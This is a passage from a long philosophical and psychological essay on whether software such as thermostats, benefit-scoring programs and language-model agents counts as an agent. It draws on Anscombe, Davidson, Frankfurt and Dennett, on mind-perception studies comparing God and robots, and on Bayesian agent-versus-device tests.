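# Are artificial agents really agents? Algorithmic, human and divine agency compared

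## What does it mean to call something an agent?

An agent is something that acts, rather than something that is only acted upon. When a woman posts a letter, she is an agent and the letter is not. The word comes from the Latin *agere*, to do or to drive, and several disciplines use it as a technical term. Computer scientists apply it to programs and robots. Philosophers usually keep it for beings that act for reasons. Theologians apply it to God, who theists believe acts in and on the world, and to creatures, which they believe act under God. Software companies sell "AI agents" that search the web, write and run code, and buy things, so the old question of what counts as acting now applies to products too.

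Some of the disagreement over whether such products really act is about the machines, but much of it is about the word "agent", which has at least four established uses.

### Four uses of the word

In the widest sense, which is also very old, an agent is anything that produces a change in something else. Medieval scholastics such as Thomas Aquinas called it an *agens*, and called whatever undergoes the change a *patiens*, or patient. In *Action*, Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum start from the same contrast. A fire is active with respect to the log it burns, and the log is passive with respect to the fire. But they add that ants building a nest, or a cat stalking a bird, act in a sense in which the fire does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, agents in the broad causal sense are virtually everywhere, because things affect one another virtually everywhere.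 We therefore learn very little about a machine by learning that it is an agent in this sense.

In law and commerce, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, and whose actions can bind that person. If a landlord authorises an agent to sign a lease, the agent's signature commits the landlord. Agency in this sense is a relation between two parties who have agreed to it, and the agent's own aims hardly matter.

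The third use belongs to computer science. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* first appeared in 1995, define an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A percept is whatever the sensors take in, such as a camera image for a robot or the contents of a file for a piece of software. A function from the history of an agent's percepts to its actions describes the agent fully. Striano's *Can artificial agents act?* reports that they would even replace the term "artificial intelligences" with "artificial agents". But their definition includes no theory of mind, and they acknowledge that it is loose enough to cover a pocket calculator that displays "4" on receiving "2 + 2 =". They offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems and do not claim that it separates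 agents from everything else.

Most philosophers use "agent" in the fourth sense, to mean an intentional agent, whose behaviour is guided by its beliefs and aims. Such an agent does things on purpose, and usually for reasons. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the standard conception, a being can act if and only if it can act intentionally, and its unintentional actions all come about through things it does intentionally. Much of the rest of the philosophy of action is debate about what this claim means and whether it is true.

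### Asking "Why?"

A man's arm may go up because he raised it or because a doctor was testing his reflexes. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, distinguishes these cases by whether a certain sense of "Why?" applies. It applies to intentional actions, and a positive answer to it gives a reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach "strikingly social", which is accurate because it identifies intentional actions by a kind of exchange that people have about them.

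Anscombe has to specify which sense of "Why?" she means, because many true answers to "Why?" give no reason for acting. One example is "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled." This gives what Anscombe calls a mental cause, which the speaker knows without observing himself, but he did not knock the cup off in order to do anything. In other cases the question does not apply. If someone is asked "Why are you standing on the hosepipe?" and did not know that he was, he can reject the question by saying so. Nor does the question apply to involuntary movements, such as the jerk of the body that some people feel as they fall asleep. It does apply when the answer is "For no particular reason", even though that answer gives no reason. Anscombe accepts this answer for an occasional idle act, but argues that if nobody ever had any other answer, there would be no such thing as intentional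 action.

In Anscombe's best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down, and by doing so works a pump, refills a house's water supply, and poisons the people inside, because someone has contaminated the source. For Anscombe these are several descriptions of one action, and each gives the intention in the one before it. He moves his arm to pump, and he pumps to fill the tank. If he means to kill the household, the series continues to the poisoning. If he knows about the poison but says, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job," his answer for the poisoning falls outside the range that defines intentional action, and the series stops at filling the tank. Anscombe then asks whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying so. The question is fair in the pumper's case because he has a strong motive to lie, and it is more pressing for anything that can produce fluent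 explanations of its own conduct.

Two features of Anscombe's account bear on machines. Whether an event is intentional depends on how it is described, so we cannot say whether a machine acted intentionally until we specify what it is supposed to have done. And although her test uses a question, she does not restrict intention to those who can answer it, since she allows that animals have intentions they cannot put into words.

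### Belief, desire and cause

Anscombe did not think that reasons were causes. Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), whose first essay dates from 1963, argues that they are, and his view became the standard theory.

Davidson begins with a householder who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action. Davidson explains the action by a pair of mental states, which he calls the primary reason. One is a "pro attitude", such as a desire, an urge or a moral view, towards actions of a certain kind. The other is a belief that this action, under a particular description, is of that kind. The householder wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will do it. This explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, even though flipping and alerting were the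 same event.

Anscombe might agree with much of this so far. Davidson also claims that the primary reason causes the action, and his argument rests on the word "because". For example, a guest leaving a party may want fresh air and believe that she will find some outside. She may also want to avoid her brother and believe that leaving will achieve that. Both pairs of desire and belief would justify her leaving, yet she may have left only because of her brother. Davidson holds that the second pair is then the reason why she left, since it caused her to leave. Those who deny that reasons are causes need another account of that "because", and he thought that placing an action in a wider pattern did not supply one.

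In a later essay he used the same ideas to say when a person is an agent at all. Someone who spills his coffee because he thinks it is tea, and means to spill the tea, is the agent of the spilling, because he is emptying his cup on purpose. Someone who spills it because another person jiggles his hand is not. In general, a person is the agent of an event if he did it intentionally under some description. He is then also the agent of what his action causes. A naval officer who presses a button to call for tea, and so fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*, has sunk the *Bismarck*, but he has not if a wave threw him against the button.

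Davidson follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in calling this spread of agency over consequences the accordion effect, and holds that it applies only to agents. If Jones hits a ball with a bat and the ball breaks a window, Jones broke the window. People say that the ball broke it too, but according to Davidson that is only a short way of saying that the ball's motion caused the breakage. This gives a rough and not very reliable test for machines. People readily say that an algorithm cut off someone's benefits, but we can't tell from the sentence alone whether they mean that the algorithm acted, as Jones did, or only that it caused the loss, as the ball caused the breakage.

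### The climber

Davidson himself identified a problem with the theory. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen, and the other man falls.

The climber meets every condition of the theory. He has a pro attitude towards getting rid of the weight, he believes that loosening his grip would get rid of it, and this desire and belief cause his grip to loosen. Yet he did not let go intentionally. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's reading, he performed no action at all, because his hands slipped. A second climber with the same desire and belief who coolly opens his fingers has killed somebody, while the first has suffered a dreadful accident. The two cases differ only in how the mental states cause the fingers to open.

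Philosophers call such a route a deviant causal chain. Some chains go astray outside the body. In an example that Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. David Armstrong proposed to deal with such cases by requiring that events roughly follow the agent's plan, and this man planned to kill his enemy with a bullet. That doesn't solve the climber's case, where the chain goes astray before his hands move. We could add a step, so that the belief and desire first cause him to want to loosen his hold, and this new want then causes him to loosen it. But the new want might also make him so nervous that he lets go. So the theory has to say that the mental states cause the action *in the right way*, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what the right way is.

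*On deviant causal chains* (2009), a short article in *Analysis*, argues that a causal theory needs no general criterion for deviant chains. Davidson also kept the causal theory while giving up on a full analysis. This position is defensible for human cases, because people can generally tell the nervous climber from the murderous one without a formula. It is harder to defend when the candidate agent is a machine, because nobody is practised at judging which causal routes are the right ones.

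Other philosophers think the whole approach is at fault. If an action is just an event with suitable mental events behind it, they say, then the agent does nothing and is only the place where these events happen. Some of them defend agent causation, the view that actions are caused by the person and not by any event in the person. Davidson replied with a dilemma about whether a man's causing his finger to move is a separate event from his moving it. If it is a separate event and itself an action, then moving his finger was not the basic thing he did. If it is separate but not an action, then it is a causing that is not a doing, which is more obscure than what it was meant to explain. If it is not separate, then "he caused it" adds nothing to "he did it". The dilemma is a strong objection to anyone who offers agent causation as an analysis of action, but it has less force against those who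 take agent causation as basic and say that no analysis is possible.

### The spider

Harry Frankfurt drew a different conclusion in "The Problem of Action" (1978). He thought it implausible that an action should differ from a mere happening only in what came before it. In his view, a person acts when they guide their movements as those movements occur. The climber therefore did not act, because he had lost control of his hands.

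To explain guidance, Frankfurt first defines purposive behaviour, in a passage quoted in Di Nucci's *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013). Behaviour is purposive when it is open to adjustments that compensate for interference, and when whatever explains the need for these adjustments does not also explain the adjustments themselves. The adjustments need not occur. A driver coasting downhill may be content with the car's speed and direction and never intervene, but he still guides the car because he is ready and able to intervene. Frankfurt then distinguishes purposive movements that the agent guides from those that a mechanism in him guides. For example, the widening of a person's pupils when the light fades is useful and well regulated, but it is not something he does.

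One argument for keeping beliefs and intentions out of the definition of agency comes from Frankfurt's example of a spider. When a spider walks across a table, it directs the movements of its own legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them in the same pattern, the spider is not directing them. Frankfurt holds that this difference between acting and being moved is the same in spiders and humans. According to the lecture slides *Frankfurt’s Argument from Spiders*, spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate, so intention cannot explain the difference in their case. If the difference is the same in humans, intention cannot explain it there either.

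The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. One option is to reject the claim about spiders. A companion set of slides, *Don’t Spiders Have Intentions?*, discusses this objection and shows *Portia labiata*, a spider from the Philippines, stalking a spitting spider. Such a hunter at least makes the premise less obvious than it looks. The slides also quote a view on Frankfurt's side, that many animals control what they do flexibly without having intentions made up of concepts. The other option is to reject the claim that the contrast is the same in both cases. A follower of Davidson can say that the spider has a simpler kind of agency, and that his theory was only ever about the intentional kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests this reading of the standard theory, and it seems the best reply. But anyone who accepts it has given up the claim that all action derives from intentional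 action, and has allowed for agents that have no beliefs.

Di Nucci sides with Frankfurt. He argues that the climber and the wild pigs trouble people because control is missing in both cases, which suggests that any account of action should include control. He concedes that the inference is not conclusive, since a causal theorist may find a way to build control out of the right mental causes. *The Guidance Theory of Action*, a critical review, instead recommends returning to Anscombe because her approach can also handle passive and habitual actions. Neither argument closes a gap in Frankfurt's account. To apply his distinction between guidance by the agent and guidance by a mechanism inside the agent, one must already know what the agent is. Identifying the agent is seldom a problem with a person or a spider, but it is the question in dispute with a machine.

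### Three machines

The first machine is a thermostat. A sensor measures a room's temperature, and a switch turns the boiler on when the temperature falls below a setting and off when the room is warm enough. Striano recalls that the mathematician Norbert Wiener used the thermostat in 1948 as an example of feedback, in which the result of a system's operation returns to the system and corrects it.

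The second is a program that scores benefit claims. A welfare office enters a claimant's income, rent, household size and past corrections. The program combines these into a score for the risk of error or fraud, using weights that its developers derived from old cases. If the score exceeds a certain threshold, the office holds the payment and opens an inquiry. This is an automated decision system, a program whose output determines or influences a decision about a person. It carries no information from one claim to the next and does not track what happens to the claimant.

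The third is a language-model agent, which is a language model run in a loop with tools and memory so that it can carry out tasks. The model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose numerical weights developers have adjusted by training it on text. It takes a stretch of text and calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of a word. A program picks one fragment, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete. On its own, the model produces only text. If someone asks for a train ticket, it may return a sensible paragraph about trains, but it cannot buy the ticket.

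To get from the paragraph to the ticket, developers wrap the model in an ordinary program, which works roughly like this:

1. The program assembles a text that contains general instructions, the user's task, a description of the available tools, and a record of everything so far.
2. It passes the text to the model. Developers have trained the model so that, where a tool would help, its output contains a request in a fixed format, for instance a timetable search with two stations and a date.
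3. The program detects the request, runs the search and adds the results to the record.
4. It then goes back to the first step, and continues until the model's output contains a final answer, or until the run reaches a limit on time or money.

The tools determine what the system can affect. A payment tool, for example, lets it spend the user's money, whereas a timetable search only lets it look things up. The system also needs memory, because the weights ordinarily stay fixed during a run and the network itself carries nothing over from one step to the next. Continuity depends on the record. When the record grows longer than the model can take in at once, the program replaces old parts with summaries, or saves notes to a file and fetches them later. If someone wiped the record and the notes halfway through, the next step would begin with no trace of the train journey. It is therefore odd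 to call the network alone the agent, especially as the same weights may be serving thousands of other users at that moment. The whole arrangement, while it runs, is a better candidate.

### The same machine, agent and not agent

Set against the four uses, the machines come out as follows.

| Use of "agent" | Thermostat | Benefit scorer | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces an effect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
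| Represents a principal | No | Not in the legal sense | Not in the legal sense, though it runs errands for a user |
| Receives percepts and performs actions | Yes, in a trivial way | Yes, if a score counts as an action | Yes |
| Acts intentionally | Few would say so | Doubtful | Disputed |

The first three rows should be fairly uncontroversial. On the first, all three machines change things. On the second, the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of US common law, classes computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. A legislature could change that classification without any change to the programs. On the third, Russell and Norvig's definition covers all three machines, as well as the calculator. Someone who calls the train-booking system "obviously an agent" and someone who calls it "obviously just a program" may therefore both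 be right, one in the third sense and the other in the fourth.

The fourth row is where they can really disagree, and the accounts of action above give them grounds to, as the thermostat shows. Anscombe compares a shopper's list with the list that a detective makes while following him round the shop. If the basket and the list differ, the shopper has bought the wrong things, whereas the detective has written the wrong things down. A thermostat's setting is like the shopper's list, since the way to correct a mismatch is to heat the room, not change the setting. The thermostat also meets the first part of Frankfurt's definition, because it keeps the boiler on for longer if someone opens a window. But a householder chose the setting. And there is nothing in the thermostat beyond the regulating mechanism, so it is hard to see what could be related to that mechanism as a person is related to his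 pupils.

If we ask why the benefit scorer flagged a claim, the answer is that the rent was high for the stated income. That is a cause of the score, and perhaps evidence of an error, but we have to ask the welfare office what the flagging was *for*. The language-model agent is harder to place. When asked why it opened a second timetable, it can answer "to compare the fares", which is the kind of answer Anscombe was looking for. Davidson's question about "because" then applies again: did the second search take place for that reason, or is the answer only a plausible thing to say afterwards?

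The climber's case has a parallel in machines. Suppose the system's record contains a plan to delete an old file, and the program crashes while processing the plan, destroying the file. The plan led to the outcome it described, but the system did not delete the file in the way it deletes one with a tool. So a match between plan and result is not enough to show that a machine acted.

Whether any of these machines has beliefs and aims depends on what it takes to have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two main positions. On the first, it is enough that treating a thing as a believer yields good predictions, so there is no obvious obstacle to counting some machines as intentional agents. Realists also require internal states that really represent the world and the goal, and they think it far from obvious that artificial systems have any. A follower of Davidson would add that these states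 must cause the machine's output in the right way, but no one has yet explained in general terms what the right way is, either for machines or for people like Davidson's climber.

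## To whom and to what do people attribute agency?

Someone who saw only the moving legs of Frankfurt's spider could not tell whether the spider or the boy with the strings was moving them. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how people interpret such movements, and it takes very little to make people see an agent.

### Triangles in a house

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. The film-makers moved the cardboard shapes a short distance between exposures.

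The experimenters asked a first group of 34 simply to write down what happened. One woman described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, but by her last sentence she was calling the large triangle "he". The other 33 described the actions of living beings, mostly people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In the usual version, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

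A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as persons. All but one of them used words like "aggressive" or "bully" for the large triangle. A third group of 44 was told the same but saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, though their stories varied far more. Only the first group, which had no such instructions, is good evidence that people see agents without prompting.

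The other answers better show how viewers arrive at a motive. When the disc enters the house during the fight, 92 per cent of the second group said it went in for protection or out of fear. When the large triangle enters a moment later, viewers who gave a reason said it was going after the disc, though each event is just a shape crossing a line. Heider and Simmel conclude that viewers take the motive from what happens before, after and around the movement, since the movement alone does not reveal it.

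They also ask why everyone saw the triangle push the door rather than the reverse, although the two move together in contact. They answer that the triangles and the disc also move when nothing is touching them, whereas the door never does. Viewers therefore treat the triangles and the disc as persons, who can start a movement themselves.

Starting to move without a push is a fair sign of agency in everyday life, but it was misleading in this film. Someone else was moving the cardboard, as with the spider on strings, although 33 of the 34 viewers attributed agency to it. According to *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, other works have cited the study more than 3,000 times, and many researchers went on using the original film, so a good deal of later work depends on that one film.

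### Comparing God with a robot

Researchers had generally assumed that people rank things on a single scale from less mind to more. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) tested this assumption with an online survey about 13 characters. Seven were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, an adult woman, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a pet dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a "sociable" robot called Kismet.

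Eighteen surveys each dealt with one mental capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans. For all 78 possible pairs of characters, the respondent judged on a five-point scale which had more of that capacity. Six more surveys asked for personal judgements, such as which character the respondent liked more. The results come from 2,399 surveys completed by 2,040 people.

Gray and colleagues then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across characters. They found two groups, which together explained 97 per cent of the variation. The first, which they called Experience, explained 88 per cent and contains hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. The second, which they called Agency, explained only 8 per cent and contains self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought.

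Respondents rated adult humans high on both Agency and Experience, and God high on Agency but low on Experience. *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (Weisman, Dweck and Markman, 2017) summarises the robot's ratings as very low on Experience and middling on Agency. Respondents therefore saw both God and the robot as having little capacity to feel, but God as having much more agency.

The two dimensions also correlated with different moral judgements. Respondents were asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. Their answers correlated strongly with Agency (0.82) and only weakly with Experience (0.22). When they were asked which character it would be more painful to harm, the correlation was 0.85 for Experience and 0.26 for Agency. Gray and colleagues connect this with the distinction between moral agents, who can do right or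 wrong, and moral patients, who can be wronged. Each correlation is based on only 13 characters.

The survey didn't ask people whether God or the robot Kismet was an agent. The researchers found a group of capacities and then named it "agency", and most of those capacities are ones philosophers would look for in an intentional or moral agent. A triangle that chases a disc doesn't need memory or morality to look like an agent in the weaker sense. Kismet's middling score therefore doesn't mean that people thought it was only partly able to act.

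The descriptions may have affected the scores as well. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) contains the texts that respondents read. The one for Kismet says that the robot "perceives" social signals and sends "his own signals" back, which already suggests that the robot has a mind before respondents answer the first question. The one for God mentions a common belief in a creator who is the ultimate source of knowledge, power and love, and then tells respondents to go by their own beliefs.

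Seventy per cent of the respondents were Christian and 19 per cent had no religion. The more religious half gave God more Agency than the less religious half did, and gave less to the chimpanzee, the dog, the girl and the woman. These differences may be due to chance, since Gray and colleagues made 234 such comparisons and found 23 statistically significant, when about 12 would be expected by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. A more basic difficulty is that it is unclear how an atheist should answer when asked whether God or a frog is better at planning. A low rating for God could mean that the atheist thinks of God as a bad planner, but more likely it means that they don't believe God exists. The average combines such answers with those of believers.

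### Body, heart and mind

Weisman and colleagues accept that the two dimensions describe how people compare *characters*, but deny that people divide up mental life in the same way. The earlier surveys each covered a single capacity, so a respondent answering about joy never had to consider how joy is related to pain or planning. Weisman and colleagues instead had each participant rate one character, or in one study two, on 40 capacities from 0 (not at all capable) to 6 (highly capable).

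In the first study, 200 people rated the capacities of a beetle and 205 rated those of a robot. The researchers chose these two because people disagree about what each can do, and the disagreements show which capacities go together in people's minds. A second study repeated the first with 406 new participants, and a third had each participant rate the beetle and the robot side by side. In the fourth, 431 people each rated one of 21 entities, from a stapler to an adult human.

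All four studies produced three groups of capacities, which Weisman and colleagues call body, heart and mind. Body covers hunger, pain and tiredness; heart covers social emotions and morality; and mind covers perception, memory and the pursuit of goals. The parts of agency were spread across all three groups rather than forming a group of their own.

| Capacity | Group in Gray and colleagues | Group in Weisman and colleagues |
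|---|---|---|
| Telling right from wrong | Agency | Heart |
| Self-control or self-restraint | Agency | Heart |
| Planning, working toward a goal | Agency | Mind |
| Memory | Agency | Mind |
| Thought | Agency | Heart in two studies, body in two |
| Making choices | Not included | Mind |
| Having free will | Not included | Body |

It looks odd that free will was grouped with hunger, since philosophers usually connect it with reason. Weisman and colleagues suspect that in everyday speech "free will" can mean starting to move without an outside cause. If so, their participants relied on the same sign as the viewers of the triangles. The capacity to have intentions, which matters most to philosophers of action, belonged about equally to all three groups.

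The finer division matters for robots. Participants readily agreed that a robot can see things and sense temperatures, which the two-part scheme would count as experience. They largely denied that it has free will or can tell right from wrong, which that scheme would count as agency. A single "agency score" for a machine hides this split, because someone may well think that a robot pursues goals but has no will of its own.

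Whether people seem to have two dimensions in mind or three depends on how researchers ask them. When Weisman and colleagues repeated the original pairwise design with 248 people, they again found something close to experience and agency, although the two now explained roughly equal shares of the variation (39 and 42 per cent). They found two dimensions again when 549 people compared the characters on all 40 capacities. Three dimensions emerge from comparing capacities rather than characters, so neither number is simply the structure of the ordinary concept. The three-part scheme leaves God's position open, because the four main studies did not include God. The researchers expected that people, especially the non-religious, would find God's capacities difficult or confusing to rate.

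### Blessed by the algorithm

In *Blessed by the algorithm*, Singler (2020) studied what people write unprompted rather than how they answer survey questions. She searched Twitter for the phrase in her title and found 181 English-language posts from September 2014 to October 2019. "The algorithm" here is the software that determines which videos a site recommends, whose posts other users see, or which driver gets the next passenger.

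She sorted the posts by hand into seven types. The largest group, 54 posts, only reported being blessed. Another 33 were about luck in gig work such as driving, 31 about the success or failure of something the user had put online, and 19 about good recommendations. Fifteen had openly religious elements, such as prayer or altars, seven were negative and three referred to science fiction. The remaining 19 combined two types. A search for "cursed by the algorithm" found only seven posts in the same period.

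Some of the posts describe the algorithm as a chooser. One calls a lucky user "the chosen one", and another claims that only the most virtuous media consumers will receive a blessing. Several speak of "algorithm gods". Singler suggests that secrecy encourages this way of talking, at least among gig workers, who depend on the system for income but cannot see how it assigns jobs. *Comment by Evolvi to Singler* (2023) describes the phrase as attributing a quasi-magical character to artificial intelligence.

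It is hard to say how many of these people meant it. The earliest post is a joke about chewing gum, whose maker will be "blessed" because it has money. All 33 posts about gig work, nearly a fifth of the collection, were comments on a single message from March 2018, in which a Twitter executive, Keith Coleman, quoted his Lyft driver. Singler acknowledges that the phrase is uncommon and that the posts mix parody and metaphor with real claims about how the world works, and she does not try to prove that the habit is growing. She argues that jokes and metaphors can still shape what people come to believe. That may be right, but the posts can't confirm it. They do show that the language of divine favour comes easily to people talking about software.

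### Does thinking about God change how people treat machines?

If people do think of God and of algorithms in similar ways, reminding them of one might change how they respond to the other. Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, reported such an effect in eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 participants. People with God in mind were more willing to consider an AI system's recommendation, and relied less on human recommenders, for choices ranging from food and entertainment to mutual funds and dental procedures. Data on the use of automated investment advisers by 53,563 people in 21 countries were consistent with this.

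They argue that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them how fallible humans are and makes human advice somewhat less appealing. This explanation has little to do with seeing a machine as godlike. They also tested the idea that God and AI seem alike because both are mysterious, and found no support for it. So if the effect is real, it is about trust, and a person can follow a machine's advice, as she follows a map, without thinking that the machine acts.

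Thinking about God may not make people more accepting of artificial intelligence in decision-making. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated the original study's five online experiments in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, following its procedures closely. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the replication as failed. The effects were not statistically different from zero, and in four of the five experiments the correlations were 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00. Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments and could not explain why the effect had disappeared.

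Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, suggest that the effect may depend on how well participants followed the instructions meant to bring God to mind and on what they already thought of AI. Both are possible, but an effect that depends on people's existing attitudes to AI is narrower than the one first announced. It would be unwise to build on it until someone shows it under those conditions in a new sample.

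Other researchers have looked for an influence in the opposite direction. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* reports that learning about AI lowered people's religious conviction in a preregistered experiment, in which 1,400 participants read about three advances either in AI or in other sciences. The experimenters suspected that people see AI, like God, as working outside the laws of nature. They tested this by asking how strongly people associate AI with such laws, though they admit that being associated with laws is not the same as being bound by them. More recently, Zheng (2026) proposed in *In God We Trust In AI We Ask* that religious life may make people more open to moral advice from AI, partly because it cultivates a sensitivity to agency and a habit of thinking of things in human terms. The two ideas are compatible, since a person's faith might weaken while the habits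 it taught her remain.

### Attribution and truth

The robot ratings are a poor guide to what people now think of language-model agents. Kismet communicated through gaze, facial expression and babbling, and Weisman and colleagues recruited their participants in the winter of 2015–16, years before chatbots built on large language models reached the public. Language-model agents can answer when someone asks why they did something, which gives people a sign of agency that neither Kismet nor a triangle could give.

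In the older findings, respondents rated God high on planning and self-control but low on hunger and fear. This counts against the claim that, as people ordinarily understand it, nothing can plan or exercise self-control unless it can also feel hunger and fear. The ratings don't show whether people are right to separate these capacities, just as a low rating for a robot doesn't show whether the robot has goals.

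Unlike having a certain body temperature, being an agent may partly consist in being open to a certain kind of interpretation. Some philosophers hold a similar view about belief and desire. But they ask whether the interpretation yields good predictions, and counting the people who share it does not answer that. The women who saw a jealous man in a cardboard triangle summarized the film very well, but the film was over, so they could not test whether their interpretation predicted what the triangle would do next.

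## Is something an agent if treating it as one predicts what it does?

Heider and Simmel's viewers explained what a triangle had already done. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the harder test of whether treating a thing as an agent predicts what it will do next. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) argues that a thing really has beliefs and desires if such predictions are reliable over a wide range of behaviour. Dennett calls such a thing an intentional system.

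Philosophers call this kind of view interpretationism. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) describes it as roughly the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them, and is rational, explains its behaviour well. The paper also counts Davidson among the view's defenders. If this view is right, careful prediction could settle whether a machine acts intentionally.

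### Three stances

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we find out what the thing is made of and what is acting on it, then apply the laws of physics. A cook takes this stance when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume that the thing will work as its makers intended. Most people can tell from the dial when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it contains springs or silicon chips. But they need the physical stance to predict what the clock will do when full of liquid helium.

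To take the intentional stance toward something, we first decide to treat it as a rational agent. We then work out what it ought to believe, given its situation. Dennett's first rule is to assume it believes all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. Next we work out what it ought to want, which for people includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. Finally, we predict that it will do whatever would best achieve those aims if those beliefs were true.

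Dennett imagines someone eavesdropping on Mrs Gardner's telephone call. The caller will be home within the hour and is bringing the boss to dinner, so she asks the caller to buy some wine on the way. The eavesdropper can predict that a car will soon stop outside with two people and a bottle in it. Dennett also imagines a Martian who makes the same prediction purely from physics. The Martian has to calculate every turn and every touch of the brakes, and can't understand how the eavesdropper managed it with so little information.

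Robert Nozick introduced the Martians as an objection. If beings cleverer than us could predict our behavior without mentioning beliefs, perhaps we have beliefs only from the point of view of observers as limited as ourselves. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, and the market will respond the same way to all of them. Only someone who sees these movements as placing an order can see what they have in common. We are free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact. Dennett therefore considers himself a mild realist. He accepts that when people deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe.

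### The lectern and the thermostat

According to Dennett, the intentional stance works a little even on clams, apple trees and lightning, so he needs to explain what it excludes. His test case is the lectern he is speaking from. If we suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett rejects this because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

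An engineer could make a similar complaint about the thermostat, since she can predict what it does from its circuit. Dennett still counts it as a believer. He first grants it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or the boiler is on, and then removes most of their content. The device has no concept of heat or boilers, and the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone wired it differently. At most it "believes" that something or other is too much this way or that.

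Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the mechanism could do, so it becomes more reasonable to say that its internal states are about heat and this room. He finds no "magic moment" at which real belief begins. The difference between a thermostat and a person is one of degree, though it is very large.

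This account explains well how meaning could come gradually, but it doesn't show that the plain thermostat has any, because the objection to the lectern still applies. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a better place to draw the line. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many cues. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, but "it wants food" does. The plain thermostat fails this test because one simple mechanism explains every time it switches the boiler on. The thermostat that watches for shivering and shops for fuel has a better claim to meaning, because its various activities have in common that they keep people warm.

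### Evidence or definition

Dennett later said that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes this wording and expects many readers to find it too dependent on the interpreter. He proposes a realist version, on which the success of intentional explanations is evidence that a system is an agent but is not what makes it one. He compares agency with gravity, which physicists accept because it explains so much, without supposing that gravity is just the success of their explanations.

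The two views agree about most cases, but they differ over whether treating something as an agent could predict its behaviour perfectly even if it weren't one. On List's view, this is possible. On the other view, it is impossible because being predictable in this way is what agency consists in.

List also sets a higher standard for attributing agency. Intentional agency is one of his three conditions for free will, and in discussing free will he concludes that we should not regard the thermostat or a chess computer as making choices. Both can be explained mechanically, and that explanation may well be simpler. He would conclude otherwise about a system too complex to explain in practice without referring to beliefs and goals.

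The phrase "practically infeasible" seems to make the test depend on the observer again, since what is infeasible for one engineer may be routine for another. This matters less for List than it would for Dennett, because evidence can depend on the observer even when the fact does not. But List then has to say what the fact is. His definitions suggest that it consists in the system having internal states that represent how things are and how they should be, and that affect what it does. One contributor to the Alignment Forum discussion *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter* makes a similar point about prediction, arguing that an intentional description should mirror the causal processes that produce the behaviour if it is to remain accurate in unfamiliar situations.

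### Agents against devices

"Explains well" is a comparative notion, and both Dennett and List leave the comparison informal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned it into a calculation. They call a system a device if we describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by a goal that it pursues. They then ask how probable the observed behaviour would be under each description. If the two start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

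P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

One test of this idea used a triangle moving through a simulated maze with four coloured balloons. The two hypotheses were that the triangle was a device or that it was an agent. A device chooses its next move from its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. There are 24 possible situations with four moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion possible rules. An agent heads for one of the balloons, though it may sometimes take a wrong step. Each hypothesis averages over all its versions, so it gains little from including one rule or goal that happens to fit.

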